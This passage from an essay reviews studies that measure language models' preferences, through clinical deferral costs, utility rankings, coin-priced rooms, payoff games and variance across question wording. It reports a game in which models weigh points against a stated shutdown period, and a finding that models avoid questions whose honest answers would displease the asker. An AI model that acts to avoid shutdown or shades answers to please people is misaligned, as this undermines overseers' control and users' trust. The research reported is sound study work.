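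The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They also asked each model which costs it would use. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one under the costs it reported, and under the costs fitted to its decisions. For the last column, they included in the question the probability the model had given earlier, and fitted the costs again.

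| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models often misstated the costs their decisions implied, in particular exaggerating how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help. The comparison favours the fitted costs, since the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but some gaps are very large. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported costs matched none of its diabetes decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%.

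In some tasks the models almost always deferred. With so little switching between deferring and deciding, their choices show little except that their aversion to deferring was low. When the question included a probability, even the model's own, the models deferred less and their implied aversion to deferring rose. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating the uncertainty changes the models' effective preferences. But they ask the model whether it *can* make a decision, and a model may treat a supplied number as the information it was missing. Deferring would then reflect both how well informed the model judges itself to be and its aversion to deferring.

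The researchers also told the models how heavily to weigh each mistake. The weightings implied by their choices usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short of the target or overshot it. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had the most such failures.

If costs and beliefs are separate, the fitted costs should help predict what happens when a prompt changes only one of them. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56 for prompts that stated costs, but −0.26 for prompts that supplied accurate probabilities, where the predictions were no help. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but that is partly circular, because the predictions then used the decisions they were meant to predict.

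This design can separate a reward from a cost if the model acts on the probabilities it reports. A missed illness is a bad outcome, so in Ernie's formula it would be a negative reward. Deferring is more like the climb, since it costs the same whatever the patient turns out to have. Adding noise that shifted the reported probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, so small errors in those reports seem to do little harm. But the design can't show whether a model avoids missed illnesses for the patient's sake or for some other reason.

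### Choosing between outcomes for free

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these to the models' answers with the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

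Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the first outcome about 84% of the time. Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

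Neither outcome costs the model anything, so the choice resembles Ernie's when both treats are on the short box. The design doesn't have to separate reward from cost, but it can't show what a model would give up for an outcome. Unlike Ernie, the model only says which outcome it prefers, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves call their main method one of *stated* preferences. A model could answer consistently just by drawing on what people usually think is better.

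If the rankings guide behaviour, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, which predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind. They then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the entry won. A panel of other models compared the entries without seeing which outcome each could fund.

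| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better work, but they didn't do it for the outcomes they ranked highly. Perhaps this is because many of the outcomes were lives saved in different countries or religions, and a model may want to save lives whoever they belong to. It may also not believe that the sponsor exists. But harmful outcomes from an equally fictional sponsor did make the work worse, so the models weren't simply ignoring the stakes. At the least, a consistent ranking is weak evidence that a model will give something up to get what it ranks highly.

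### Attaching a price

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms. One held letters on topics the model had said it liked, another held coding problems, another repetitive tasks and another harsh criticism. In some sessions, the model had 200 coins, and entering the room with its preferred topics cost 20 while the room of criticism cost 2. In others, entering the room with its preferred topics earned the model 2 coins and the room of criticism earned it 20. The table gives the average number of letters read per session.

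| Model and condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, no coins | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, rooms cost coins | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, rooms pay coins | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, no coins | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, rooms cost coins | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, rooms pay coins | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read most about its favourite topics even at ten times the price. Sonnet 4 lost most of its preference when rooms cost coins, and it favoured criticism when reading criticism paid. Sonnet 3.7, the oldest model, had no clear favourite when no coins were involved but read mostly criticism when that paid best.

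It is unclear whether giving up 20 coins was any sacrifice for Opus 4, whereas the mink in the similar door experiment certainly had to work harder to push heavier doors. The model could use the coins only to enter rooms, and one payment let it read as many letters in a room as it liked. Even if it had paid for each letter separately, it would have spent 194 of its 200 coins in an average session. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend. The models also handled money badly, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it hadn't.

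Yet the models pursued coins when they could earn them. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, partly by walking in and out of the room that paid the most. It may have taken the announced payments as a hint about what it was supposed to do. Researchers can't use this design to separate how much a model values a room from the cost of entering it unless they know what a coin is worth to the model. They would also need to test more prices and run sessions in which the favourite room was cheap and the others expensive.

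Games can measure how much of its own payoff a model will give up for someone else's, if researchers correctly account for the model's mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three models play games in which helping a partner or the environment could lower their own payoff. They estimated the models' preferences together with several kinds of mistake, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last move. On standard tests of generosity, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, but in the games they gave almost no weight to their partner's. However, the payoffs are tokens the model can't spend, so giving them up may not be a real sacrifice.

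### What could cost a model something?

Climbing leaves Ernie out of breath, but nobody knows whether anything is a strain for a language model in that way, so some researchers state a penalty in the prompt. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, whose length is rated from 0 to 10. If a model chooses 3 when the rating is 6 or lower and 2 when it is higher, the threshold shows how long a shutdown must be to outweigh one extra point. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues found such thresholds in four models. Each gave up points in at least one game once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough.

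A threshold like this shows how the model trades off two things that exist only in the prompt. The prompt for the shutdown game also states that the model's goal is to get the most points, so a model that picks 3 may be following instructions, and one that picks 2 may be continuing a story about an agent that fears shutdown. There would be better evidence that the model itself disvalues the penalty if it also avoided the penalty in other settings, where the prompt didn't describe it as bad.

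A choice between tasks is less hypothetical when the model has to do the one it picks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models such a choice, between a shorter and a longer version of a task. They measured effort in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces. For the same amount of text, models tended to choose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among models that reason before answering, the stronger ones also tended to choose longer creative tasks, so extra text can't be a fixed cost like the height of a box.

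Comparing tasks of equal length separates a dislike of length from a dislike of the task, but it doesn't show what the model dislikes about the task. Sorting 160 words leaves more room for error than sorting 80, while a metaphor can hardly be wrong, so a model might avoid long lists to give correct answers. Wang and colleagues also accept that tokens may be a poor measure of effort.

Some apparent costs are unrelated to length. In another of their experiments, models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The estimated effect implies that, with other features equal, a model would pick a question without this problem over one with it about 86% of the time. Giving bad news may be a cost, or pleasing the asker may be a reward, and the choices fit both explanations.

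Refusing a task can serve as a baseline. *Social Priors* (2026) gives models tasks to carry out but lets them opt out, and sets the utility of opting out at zero. A negative utility then means that the model would rather not do the task at all, just as Ernie stays on the floor when every climb takes more effort than the treat is worth. The paper also varies who benefits from the same task. For example, a user may need the result, or nobody may ever read it. This comes closer than the other designs to separating reward from cost, because it changes what the work achieves but not the work itself. It still depends on the model believing what the prompt says about who will benefit.

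### Unstable values or a poor measurement?

Small changes in a question can change a model's answer. One explanation is that the model has stable preferences but the question measures them badly. Suppose the model values two options equally, but being listed first adds 1 to an option's utility. With κ = 1, it will pick the first option 73% of the time, and a researcher who never swaps the order will mistake the effect of order for a preference. If the model instead values one option 5 more than the other, it will pick that option at least 98% of the time in either order.

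Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found something similar when 12 models chose between investments. The models ranked investments consistently, and all were risk-averse. Changing an option's position, or adding a third that was clearly worse, changed how strongly they preferred one option to another, but this affected their choices only when two options were nearly equal.

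Forcing a choice can also make indifference look like a ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above others when it had to take a side, but valued them equally when it could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values when asked directly and when given dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to take a side in both. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, which left only its clearer preferences. But when models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made few definite choices. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that models have a complete ranking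 of values that better questions would reveal.

Other results are harder to attribute to the measurement. Abels and colleagues found models that gave a partner's payoff equal weight in one setting and ignored it in another, a much larger change than switching between two closely ranked options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in a model's choices are a sign that the model has several rankings. Each ranking might be stable, and the question might determine which one the model uses. Averaging over wordings would then produce a ranking that the model never acts on.

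Researchers can also look inside a model, which they can't easily do with a shopper. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple program trained to predict the utilities fitted to a model's choices between tasks, using the model's internal activity. The researchers then alter that activity to test whether the choices change. If the choices change, the activity helps cause them. But the program's readings can reverse when the model plays an evil character, so what it detects may belong to the character.

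I think the evidence favours the view that models have real preferences, but that these hold only across similar situations. If a model had stable values and the questions were just badly designed, then correcting for the known distortions should let preferences measured in one kind of situation predict behaviour in another. Between similar situations, they do to some extent. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted more choices of the same kind, and preferences fitted to one of Abels and colleagues' games helped to predict choices in the others. But the utilities didn't predict effort, and the tests of generosity didn't reliably predict play. People are inconsistent too, as the Facebook users were about their news pages, so these failures don't show that models have no values. Still, a hospital choosing a diagnostic model should test it on the hospital's own cases, worded as its staff would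 word them, and include a probability in the prompt only if the staff will supply one.
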